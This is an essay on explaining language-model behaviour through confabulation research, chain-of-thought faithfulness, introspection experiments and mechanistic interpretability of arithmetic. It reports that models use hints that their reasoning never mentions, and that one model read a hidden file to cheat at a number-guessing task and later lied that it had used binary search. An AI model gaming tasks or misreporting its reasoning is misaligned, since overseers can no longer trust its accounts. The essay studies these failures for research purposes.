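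The stocking study reveals little about any one shopper. If position had no effect, about 25 per cent would have chosen the pair on the far right. So position swayed some of the 40 per cent who chose it, but nobody can tell which ones.

Experiments on split-brain patients concern single acts. In these patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw that only his left hemisphere could see and a snow scene that only his right could see. When asked to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and to a shovel with his left. When asked about the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had never seen the snow.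 Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account of why one acted without realizing that it is made up.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, used a card trick to test whether people with intact brains do the same. Participants chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 cases secretly handed over the rejected one. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps immediately. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70 per cent were still undetected at the end of the experiment. Some participants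 justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. The effect, called choice blindness, also appeared when the researchers swapped jams and teas chosen by 180 supermarket customers, who noticed about a third of the swaps.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, offer the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say had been cited constantly but never followed up. The experimenter knows that the participant did not choose the face in a swapped photograph, and can compare the reasons people give for real choices with those they give for choices they never made. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between the two on markers such as certainty, specificity and emotion. This similarity may mean that people make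 up their reasons for real choices as well, but it doesn't establish that, because true and false accounts of why a face is attractive would naturally use the same vocabulary.

### How blind were the choosers?

In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for reports in poor conditions, often minutes or hours after the act, when participants could have forgotten. They recommended having people think aloud during a task. They also considered reports given straight afterwards reliable if the task took less than about five to ten seconds. Their method collects the thoughts a person has, whereas someone asked "why did you choose that pair?" has to name a cause. If the shoppers never thought about position, even a perfect report of their thoughts would have omitted it.

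Choice blindness is harder to explain by forgetting, since participants gave their reasons only seconds after choosing. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped the participant recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Part of the gain may come from the extra attention to the chosen face, which would make any swap easier to notice. Still, the result suggests that people can recall a good deal about a choice that they don't mention when someone simply asks for reasons.

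Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that participants are blind to the swaps. In their main experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the program swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56.4 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. These later identifications raised the total detected to 92.1 per cent, and participants rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils also widened at swapped photographs, whether or not they mentioned the swap.

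Ten of the 41 never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the procedure, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. Knowingly inventing a reason to go along with an experimenter is not confabulation. These participants had an easier task than those in 2005, because they had five seconds to look at each picture before speaking and the swaps involved no sleight of hand. The original study also found that most swaps were still undetected at the end, so some may have gone unnoticed rather than unmentioned. But researchers can no longer assume that everyone who gives reasons without objecting has failed to notice the swap.

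### What a false account leaves standing

Even if every participant in the face experiment was sincerely mistaken, a preference for the first face may well have led them to choose it, because the trick came only after the choice. The experiment would show that people can give a convincing reason without consulting whatever led to their choice, but it would leave open whether that was a preference. Similarly, Davidson's poisoner sincerely names the wrong desire, although another of his desires caused his act.

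In the split-brain case, researchers can tell that the story about the chicken shed is false because they have a better explanation. The right hemisphere had seen snow, and the patient was trying to point to a picture that matched. This also explains the act by what someone saw and was trying to do, so the researchers have replaced one intentional explanation with another.

The stockings case is less clear. The shoppers wanted to pick the best pair and presumably believed they had. Position may have affected their choice by affecting that belief, for example if they compared the pairs from left to right and the latest one tended to look better. Someone could then accept both explanations, because the desire would explain why a shopper picked the pair that seemed best, and position would help to explain why the pair on the right seemed best.

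Confabulation weakens one kind of evidence, people's own statements of their reasons. If people are often wrong about their reasons, even a sincere statement can't settle which reason someone acted on, and it has to be compared with other evidence. The same applies to what a language model writes about itself.

### Reasons written before the answer

A model's chain of thought can be a rationalisation even though the model writes it before the answer, as Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023. In one of their tests, every worked example in the prompt had (A) as its correct answer. Models then tended to choose (A) on a new question, and wrote reasoning that argued for (A) without mentioning the pattern. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) likewise reports that models can use a chain of thought to rationalise answers that they derive from superficial cues.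 Turpin's result closely resembles the stockings experiment, where position also influenced the choice.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. A common test adds a hint to a question. In the version described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports tests of this kind on reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

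*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* maintains that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look for considerations in favour of option B, which might then lead it to choose B. Reasoning that lists those considerations would describe part of the cause truthfully but omit the professor's opinion. Anyone relying on the reasoning to catch bad behaviour would still miss something important, so *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a separate measure called monitorability. A model can look faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors.

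A more direct test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them. If a model gives the same answer with half its reasoning removed, the missing half did not produce the answer. They found that models relied heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. This makes sense if a stronger model can find more answers without writing anything down, so that its written reasoning supports a conclusion it would have reached anyway.

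Those models predate today's reasoning models. *Lie to Me* cites a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the test covered only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. So researchers can't dismiss every chain of thought as rationalisation. Chains of thought are a good source of hypotheses about an output, and a researcher can test each one by changing the prompt or the reasoning.

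### Carrying the one

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a clear mismatch between a model's account of itself and its internal process. They asked a Claude model to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools. But the researchers had traced the calculation through the model's activations and found that one path through the network approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two.

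The schoolbook account is a good justification, since it shows that 95 is correct, but it is a false description of how the model got there. The model was trained on many explanations of how people add, none of which could have described how its own network does it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people do much the same when they explain themselves, citing the reasons that anyone in their culture would cite.

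Sarkar's *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that such failures are built in. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts a text that would satisfy the request. If it has no access to the activations and weights that produced the first output, it can't report on them. Sarkar proposes calling these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they supposedly explain. The argument depends on the model lacking that access, but when a model writes an explanation in the same conversation, the network can still draw on activations it computed for the earlier text. Researchers can test whether it uses them to describe itself.

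The same model may also give different accounts of the same act. Singh and colleagues asked the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 in 15 guesses. The program that responded "higher" or "lower" was right only 70 per cent of the time, which made the task nearly hopeless, but the program's code revealed which file held the number. The model read the file in 76.8 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it after such runs whether its solution was legitimate, it answered yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they instead showed it the record to assess as an outside observer, it never answered yes. They take this difference as a sign that the model had rationalised the act.

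That is plausible, but judging an act legitimate is not quite the same as reporting a reason for it. In one chain of thought from these experiments, the model remarked that the instructions did not forbid reading the file. If it thought at the time that reading the file was allowed, then "yes, it was legitimate" could accurately state the view it had acted on, and the gap would show how unstable that view was. It is hard to choose between these readings with only 20 answers and two conditions that differ in how much of the run the model is continuing.

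The researchers also told the model that they had no logs and would disqualify illegitimate solutions. In four of 20 cases, it then falsely claimed to have used a binary search. This looks more like lying than confabulation, since the record of its actions was in the conversation and it had something to gain. If so, the best explanation of the false account might be that the model believed honesty would get it disqualified and wanted to avoid that.

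The same team asked another model, Kimi K2.5, for its reasons in the email experiment. When it had to justify each edit, it cited protecting investors in every run with a warning, legal compliance in 97 per cent and ethical concerns in 84 per cent. Yet removing the ethically troubling material from the company's files reduced warnings from 65 to 35 per cent of runs, about three times the effect of any other single change. When the model had to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first, which fits that result better. So how reliable a model's stated reasons are can depend on how someone asks for them.

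### Planted thoughts

To show that a model's report draws on its internal state, a researcher needs to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) therefore inserts a known state into the model. Lindsey first records the model's activations as it prepares to talk about a word such as "bread" and subtracts its average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern that stands for bread. Lindsey then adds this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought.

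Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Opus 4, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, at the most favourable strength and place in the network. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to notice one. A report counted as correct only if the model mentioned an injected thought before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Lindsey warns that the model may still have invented the other details in such a report, for instance that the thought feels "overly intense". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found no false alarms across a wide range of prompts. Researchers who repeated the experiment on large open models concluded that a model can often detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then guesses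 a common word such as "apple".

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. The model reads a sentence and is asked what word comes to mind, but the researcher fills in its reply with a random word, "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that, the model normally answers that it was an accident. If the researcher plants the pattern for bread in the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepts the word as its own and makes up a reason why bread came to mind. Planting the pattern only at the later question has no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its state before the reply, which counts against Sarkar's claim that such reports are impossible.

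But the report is false, because the researcher wrote the word "bread" and the planted pattern did not cause it. The model had a state that matched the word and treated the match as evidence that it had intended to say it. The state meets only one of Davidson's two conditions, since it fits the act but did not cause it. A model could report its states quite accurately and still be wrong about which of them produced its output.

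### Reports about tendencies

Models do better when the question is about what generally guides their choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary agents, one of them a Macbeth who was buying a condo. Each agent compared options on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and chose $a$ over $b$ when

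$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i a_i>\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i b_i,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options' scores on attribute $i$, and $\omega_i$ is the weight the agent gives it. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices by each agent and never saw the weights.

The researchers then estimated from new choices which weights each model was using, and asked the model in separate conversations to state them. The stated and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The original models, without the training, did little or no better than chance. The trained models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or inferred them from their own choices, because they could not see those choices when they answered. Those two possibilities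 had made the human studies hard to interpret.

Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports of weights the models had not learned in the experiment, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. The best figure for people in a comparable task is about 0.80. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose like Macbeth might also have taught a model to describe Macbeth's preferences, without the process behind its choices affecting the description when the model gives it.

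A model's self-descriptions can also change with its character. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure computer code, which made them more harmful in general. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse this. Across 15 models, measured harmfulness and the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, but the ratings fell too far after the second round of training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the retrained trivia models still scored 0.43 for harmfulness on average but rated themselves at 0.14.

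A model can also learn to do something well before it can describe what it does. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model partway through training on a decision task made decisions that correlated at 0.82 with the correct ones, but the correlation between its decisions and its descriptions of them was only 0.25. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. The paper calls a report "introspection" only if it is accurate and grounded, which requires the report to share a cause with the behaviour it describes.

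### Could a stranger do as well?

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders has become the standard test of whether a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information about its own workings that other models lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt, and found that each model predicted its own responses better than other models could, but only on simple tasks. A model could also predict its response correctly by silently working it out and then describing it, which would not explain why it responds that way.

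In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain themselves did so better than other models trained to explain them, even more capable ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This held for every family tested. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models learned to explain themselves from a fixed set of examples while their behaviour gradually drifted away from what the examples described. Their explanations changed to match the new behaviour, which would not have happened if the models had only memorised the examples.

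In an experiment by other researchers, cited in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), models predicted the randomness setting of their own sampling no better than that of other models. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

In 2026, researchers had an AI agent look for surprising behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, and then edit the prompts until it found the cause. One model, for instance, kept misreading the range of a simple function, and almost stopped doing so when the agent renamed two misleading parameters. The researchers used thousands of such cases to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved, even on hint questions that were not part of the training. The researchers also asked models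 openly why they had given an answer, which is the test closest to everyday questions about why a model did something. Only the larger of two models improved much on this test.

They then trained Llama, a model from another developer, on the same records of the model Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. An outsider could therefore learn from the records whatever Qwen had learned about itself. Such predictions can still be accurate and useful, as a close friend's predictions about a person can be. But the records came from running each prompt many times and checking whether a behaviour became more or less frequent, so both models had learned to predict changes in a tendency, not to identify what produced the response on a particular run.

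## Why explain a capacity instead of a single act?

The records that let Llama predict Qwen's behaviour contained regularities but no explanation of them. Cummins thinks experimental psychology is in a similar position, with many well-confirmed regularities and few explanations of them. He argues that psychology most needs to explain people's capacities.

### Regularities that need explaining

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out what became the standard philosophical account of explanation, on which we explain an event by deducing it from a law and the circumstances. For the fundraising email, the deduction might be that models mention damaging facts they find, this model found one, and so it mentioned it. Cummins would object that this generalisation, even if it had no exceptions, only restates in more general terms what we wanted explained. Molière mocked doctors for doing this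 when they said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

The laws that psychologists discover have the same limitation. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth form one consonant while the sound of another plays tend to hear something like the one they see. Citing the effect doesn't explain why a particular viewer misheard, because the viewer's mistake is an instance of it. Psychologists call such regularities effects, and Cummins thinks the name is apt, since an effect is something to be explained. Unlike the laws of motion, which apply to everything that moves, the McGurk effect occurs only in creatures with a certain make-up, so an explanation has to describe that make-up.

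Predicting something is also different from understanding it. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides, and his explanation did not improve the tables. Seventeenth-century scientists could measure how much a nail heats up when someone hammers it, but they thought of heat as a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones, so they could not explain why a cold hammer warms a nail. Conversely, an engineer can know a simple computer's complete program and still be unable to predict its next output because nobody recorded its starting state. Cummins concludes that we can understand a system well without being able to predict what it will do. If he is right, someone could understand the model without being able to say whether its next run will produce a warning.

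### Two multiplying machines

Cummins separates capacities from effects with an example of two machines that multiply. M1 uses the method taught in schools, multiplying by one digit at a time and adding the results. M2 uses repeated addition, so it works out 24 × 57 by adding up 24 copies of 57. The machines always give the same answers, but M2 takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. M1 takes about as long for either, since both multipliers have two digits, and slows down only when the number of digits goes up.

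Both machines have the capacity to multiply, but only M2 shows what Cummins calls the linearity effect, which is a by-product of its method. M2's timing is valuable evidence because we can't tell from the answers alone which method a machine uses, though nobody would build a theory of M2 just to explain its timing. The card-sorting study gave representationalists the same kind of evidence when it found that people took longer to follow an instruction with two negations.

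Such evidence can mislead. Cummins imagines a third machine, M3, that multiplies, calculates how long repeated addition would have taken, and delays its answer to match. M3's timing is part of the task it performs, so the timing no longer reveals how it multiplies. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a little like M3's delays, since the model could describe the school method without using it.

Cummins explains a capacity by functional analysis, which breaks it into simpler capacities and shows how exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the original one. An assembly line can produce a car because each station can do one simple job and the jobs follow in the right order. The simpler capacities need not belong to separate parts. A cook's ability to bake a cake breaks down into abilities to measure, mix and so on, but all of these are abilities of the whole cook. An analysis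 explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind from it, so that the way they are organised accounts for most of the original capacity. Splitting a model's ability to flag problems into abilities to flag legal problems and financial problems would therefore explain very little. It would explain more to split it into abilities to pick out a fact, detect that it is missing from another document and write a caveat.

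The philosopher Carl Craver argues that an analysis that does not identify a system's working parts either redescribes the capacity or offers a guess about how a system might have it. Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, replies that researchers can test such an analysis without first finding the parts. For example, if they think that children divide by copying numbers, multiplying and adding, they can look for separate evidence that a child has each of these abilities and uses them when dividing. Cummins agrees with mechanists such as Craver that a complete theory must eventually show how the system realises the simplest capacities in the analysis. For a person this usually has to wait for neuroscience, but researchers can already do it for some small networks.

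### Remarks in front of a painting

Noam Chomsky reached a similar view about language in a 1959 review, where he attacked B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain what people say by the stimuli in front of them. Skinner would say that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky points out that the same person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or asked about last summer's camping trip. Skinner could find a stimulus for any of these remarks, but only after hearing it. Critics make the same complaint about explaining a model's output by its beliefs and desires. Skinner wanted to do without beliefs and desires altogether, so leaving them out does not by itself make explanations of single acts any less post hoc.

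In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. A theory of competence can explain how English speakers understand sentences they have never heard, and why "flying planes can be dangerous" has two meanings. It does not explain why a speaker says a particular sentence at a particular moment. Chomsky later suggested that this question might be beyond human science, because what people say suits their situation but is not determined by it.

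That is a stronger claim than Cummins makes, and the painting example doesn't establish it. We can't predict the remark about the camping trip, but we can often explain it once we hear it, for example if the picture shows the lake where the two friends camped. The same is true of Davidson's broken window.

### The melting point of lead

In "Saving the Phenomena" (1988), James Bogen and James Woodward argue that scientific theories explain phenomena and usually not data. To find the melting point of lead, a chemist melts several samples and reads a thermometer each time. The readings differ slightly because of impurities, draughts and the angle at which the chemist views the scale. These readings are data, and they are evidence for the phenomenon that lead melts at about 327 °C. A theory of how lead atoms bond may explain the melting point, but it will not explain why the third reading was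 half a degree too low, and scientists don't consider that a flaw in the theory.

Language models produce a lot of data of this kind. In the email experiment, for example, warnings became much rarer once Singh and colleagues removed the ethically troubling material. That drop is a stable phenomenon with a plausible explanation, but the output of any one run also depends on sampling.

But Bogen and Woodward's distinction depends on what people want from the data. The third reading matters to the chemist only as evidence about lead. A doctor who reads 41 °C on a thermometer wants to know why this patient has a fever, and a theory of normal body temperature would not be enough. A researcher can treat the email as one of a hundred samples, but that particular email has consequences for the company that sent it to investors.

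### Triggers and wiring

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argues that beliefs help explain behaviour, but his account is closer to explaining a capacity than to explaining why someone acted at a given moment. He distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room cools and the thermostat turns on the heating, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever made the thermostat respond to cold by turning on the heating rather than ringing a bell, such as an electrician's earlier work.

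The distinction is meant to solve a puzzle about how the content of a belief can make a difference to behavior. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing has nothing to do with it. Similarly, if a brain state moves a muscle by its electrical properties, its meaning seems irrelevant. Dretske answers that meaning can explain how the brain came to be wired as it is. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick. Afterward, the sight of orange wings triggers a state in the jay's brain that makes it turn away. Learning connected that state to turning away because the state indicated the kind of butterfly that had made the jay sick. So what the state indicates explains why the jay responds to these butterflies by turning away, while the arrival of a butterfly explains why it does so at a particular moment.

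In the email, the passage about surveillance is the trigger, and training is the structuring cause. Training connected certain internal states to writing caveats, and on Dretske's view a state has its content because of what it indicated when training made the connection. This view is hard to apply because human judges helped decide which outputs training reinforced. A state that indicated "readers will be misled" and one that indicated "a judge will notice this omission" would have been active on many of the same examples, so the training history may not be enough to determine which content the state has. Knowing the structuring cause also doesn't tell us which of two existing connections operated on a given occasion. Davidson's poisoner, for example, had learned both to relieve suffering and to remove obstacles long before the murder.

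### 100 + 50 = 37

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained one capacity of a small network almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113 = 37. The network had one layer and was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100 per cent.

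Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into angles. This works like a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks and a pointer that moves 14 marks for each unit. For 100, the pointer moves 1,400 marks, which is twelve full turns and 44 marks. For 50, it moves 700 marks, which is six turns and 22 marks. Adding the two positions gives mark 66. The pointer also stops at mark 66 for 37, which is 100 + 50 − 113, because 518 marks is four turns and 66 marks. The dial starts again after 113 marks, just as the arithmetic does, so the network needs no separate step to subtract 113.

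The network stores each position as the sine and cosine of an angle. On a dial whose pointer moves $k$ marks per unit, the angle for a number $n$ is $2\pi kn/113$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles for the two numbers being added, the network combines them by a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 100 and 50 on the dial with $k=14$, this is $(-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) \approx -0.864$, the cosine of the angle at mark 66. A matching formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by $\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the angle for that answer. The score is 1 when the pointers for the sum and the answer coincide, and lower otherwise.

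One dial is not enough, because on this one the pointer for 45 stops at mark 65, so that wrong answer scores almost as well as 37. The network therefore uses five dials, whose pointers move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit, and adds up the scores. The table gives the total scores for four candidate answers to 100 + 50. These totals weight the dials equally, although the real network weights some slightly more than others.

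| Answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Only 37 scores 1 on every dial. The closest competitors are 53 and 21, which tie at 2.6.

There is strong evidence that the network works this way. Five waves of this form account for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores the network gives to every possible answer to every possible sum. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed almost everything else from the scores, the network's error measure fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been mostly noise.

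This is a functional analysis of the sort Cummins wants, and it extends to the network's weights. The capacity to add breaks down into capacities to turn numbers into angles, combine angles and compare positions, none of which is itself a capacity to add. The explanation doesn't mention beliefs or desires. It also explains single outputs. To see why the network answered 37 when given 100 and 50, we can put those numbers into the formulas and follow the calculation. Explaining one output of this network just means applying the explanation of the capacity to one input, because the network has only one task and performs it on every input.

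Even this network was harder to explain earlier in its training. Nanda and colleagues found that it relied on memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes through the data. It then built up the dial method over the next 8,000, while its scores on the training sums hardly changed. It shed the memorised answers only after that. Someone who saw it answer a training sum correctly after 5,000 passes could not have told from the answer how much it relied on memory rather than the dials.

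The researchers also identified what Dretske would call a structuring cause. They trained their networks with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and the dial method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not learn to generalise. Weight decay helps explain why the network adds with dials, while the input explains why it answered 37.

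### Six months after August

Like M1 and M2, other networks have the same capacity for different reasons. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work in which some networks learned another way to add, which researchers named "pizza" to contrast it with the "clock" method above. Some networks ran several methods in parallel. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives a real example to go with Cummins's imaginary multiplying machines. Its small transformer multiplies modulo 113 by turning multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 in this arithmetic, so to multiply 9 by 27, or $3^2$ by $3^3$, you can add the exponents to get $3^5$, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. A transformer of this kind does the same amount of calculation for every pair of numbers, so it would not show M2's linearity effect.

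Researchers have since found related methods in general language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three of them on the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The models represent a number by its position along a line and on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. The position on the 10-unit circle gives the last digit. According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), the same three models use a "bag of heuristics" implemented by separate neurons, some of which favour answers in a certain range or with certain digits. The two accounts may be compatible, because a neuron that favours answers ending in 5 is a crude heuristic by itself but could be one component of a method that combines several circles.

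Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. They had expected it to count around a circle, because it represents the months on a circle of twelve. The same 28 neurons perform the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". Copying in the other direction tended to make it answer 14. Although the model could turn 14 into February, it could not reliably do modular arithmetic, such as reducing 14 modulo 12, when asked directly.

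An analysis like this can also show where a capacity breaks down. Llama gets some questions about months wrong, such as "what is twenty months after October?" The sum is 10 + 20 = 30, which should lead to June. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal state from such failed questions into an ordinary addition prompt, the model produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. Its overall accuracy on months would not have revealed this. To find it, the researchers had to break the capacity into steps and examine each step on the failed questions.

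### Which capacity, and why now?

People who investigate a particular incident involving a language model need to know more than what the model can do. If a man is stabbed in his kitchen and everyone in the house that night was able to use a knife, a perfect account of how people grip and thrust would not help a court decide who did it or why. Similarly, Caesar had been able to cross rivers for years, so that ability doesn't explain why he crossed the Rubicon in January of 49 BC.

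Citing a capacity does not answer such questions, because a system can have a capacity without using it. The model in the email experiment could spot the problem with the client whether or not it wrote a warning, so that capacity cannot explain why it wrote one in some runs and not in others. Cummins could reply that a capacity and whatever triggered it together explain its exercise. That works well for the adding network, where the input triggers the calculation every time. But the model in the email experiment read the same passage about surveillance in runs with and without a warning, so adding the passage to the explanation does not account for the difference either.

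It may also be unclear which mechanism produced a particular output. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers searched GPT-2, an older model, twenty times for a small set of connections that could sustain its performance on a task. They found several sets with little overlap, each of which was enough to sustain performance. If a capacity has several sufficient mechanisms, an account of one may correctly explain how the model can do a task but be wrong about how it did it on a particular occasion.

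Single outputs also matter before anything has gone wrong. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis. The doctor may know that the model scored 95 per cent on a test of medical diagnosis, but can't tell from that whether this is one of the cases it gets wrong. The doctor could check how the model did on similar patients, but would need to know what is wrong with this patient to know which others are similar in the relevant way. These examples show that some people who have to respond to a single act need an explanation of that act, and that an explanation of the capacity behind it can't replace this. They don't refute Cummins, whose claim is about what a science of the mind should explain.

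### Would it succeed if it tried?

Explaining capacities may not get rid of the idea that a model has aims. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the philosophical idea that a person who would do something if they tried is able to do it. They propose that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task when it tries. By trying, they mean only that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task.

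They need this condition because a model can produce a correct answer without doing the task. If a user asks a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the reply "57" is correct but is no evidence that the model can add. A model that has memorised the answers to a test may likewise score well without having the capability the test was supposed to measure. And a model can fail without lacking the capability, because it was doing something else. If correct answers by coincidence do not count, the rate of success is

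$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{success}\mid\text{tries}).$$

Suppose one model tries on every task and succeeds at 9 per cent of them, while another tries on 10 per cent of the tasks and succeeds at 90 per cent of those. Both score 9 per cent. The second model is far more capable, but someone who couldn't tell when the models were trying couldn't learn this from their scores.

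Harding and Sharadin propose changing the prompt to test whether a model is trying to do something. If a model was trying to add 23 and 34 when it output "57", the output should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of the plus sign. The model that was told to reply "57" fails the first part of this test. They apply the same idea to harmful capabilities, arguing that post-training on people's preferences usually leaves a model able to write hate speech but makes it much less likely to try.

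Trying in this sense requires much less than wanting. The network that adds modulo 113 passes the test, since changing 50 to 51 changes its answer from 37 to 38, and swapping the two numbers leaves the answer at 37. But like the stutter, this behaviour is no sign that the network wants to do what it does, because it can do only one thing and could not try another means. Harding and Sharadin say that their notion of trying is thinner than the one used in the philosophy of action, and they leave open whether explaining an output by its goal must ultimately refer to an internal state such as a desire.

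The two kinds of explanation differ less when a system can do many things. A chat model that receives the email could polish the prose, protect the investors or protect the company. To measure how well it does any of these, an evaluator must first decide which one a given output was aimed at, much as we would ask what a person wanted. The evaluator would also test the answer as we would for a person, by changing something that matters to one aim and not the other. For example, to find out whether the warning was aimed at protecting investors or at keeping the company out of court, the evaluator could add a note from the company's lawyers saying that it has no legal duty to disclose the client. If the warning still appears, there is less reason to explain it as an attempt to avoid a lawsuit.

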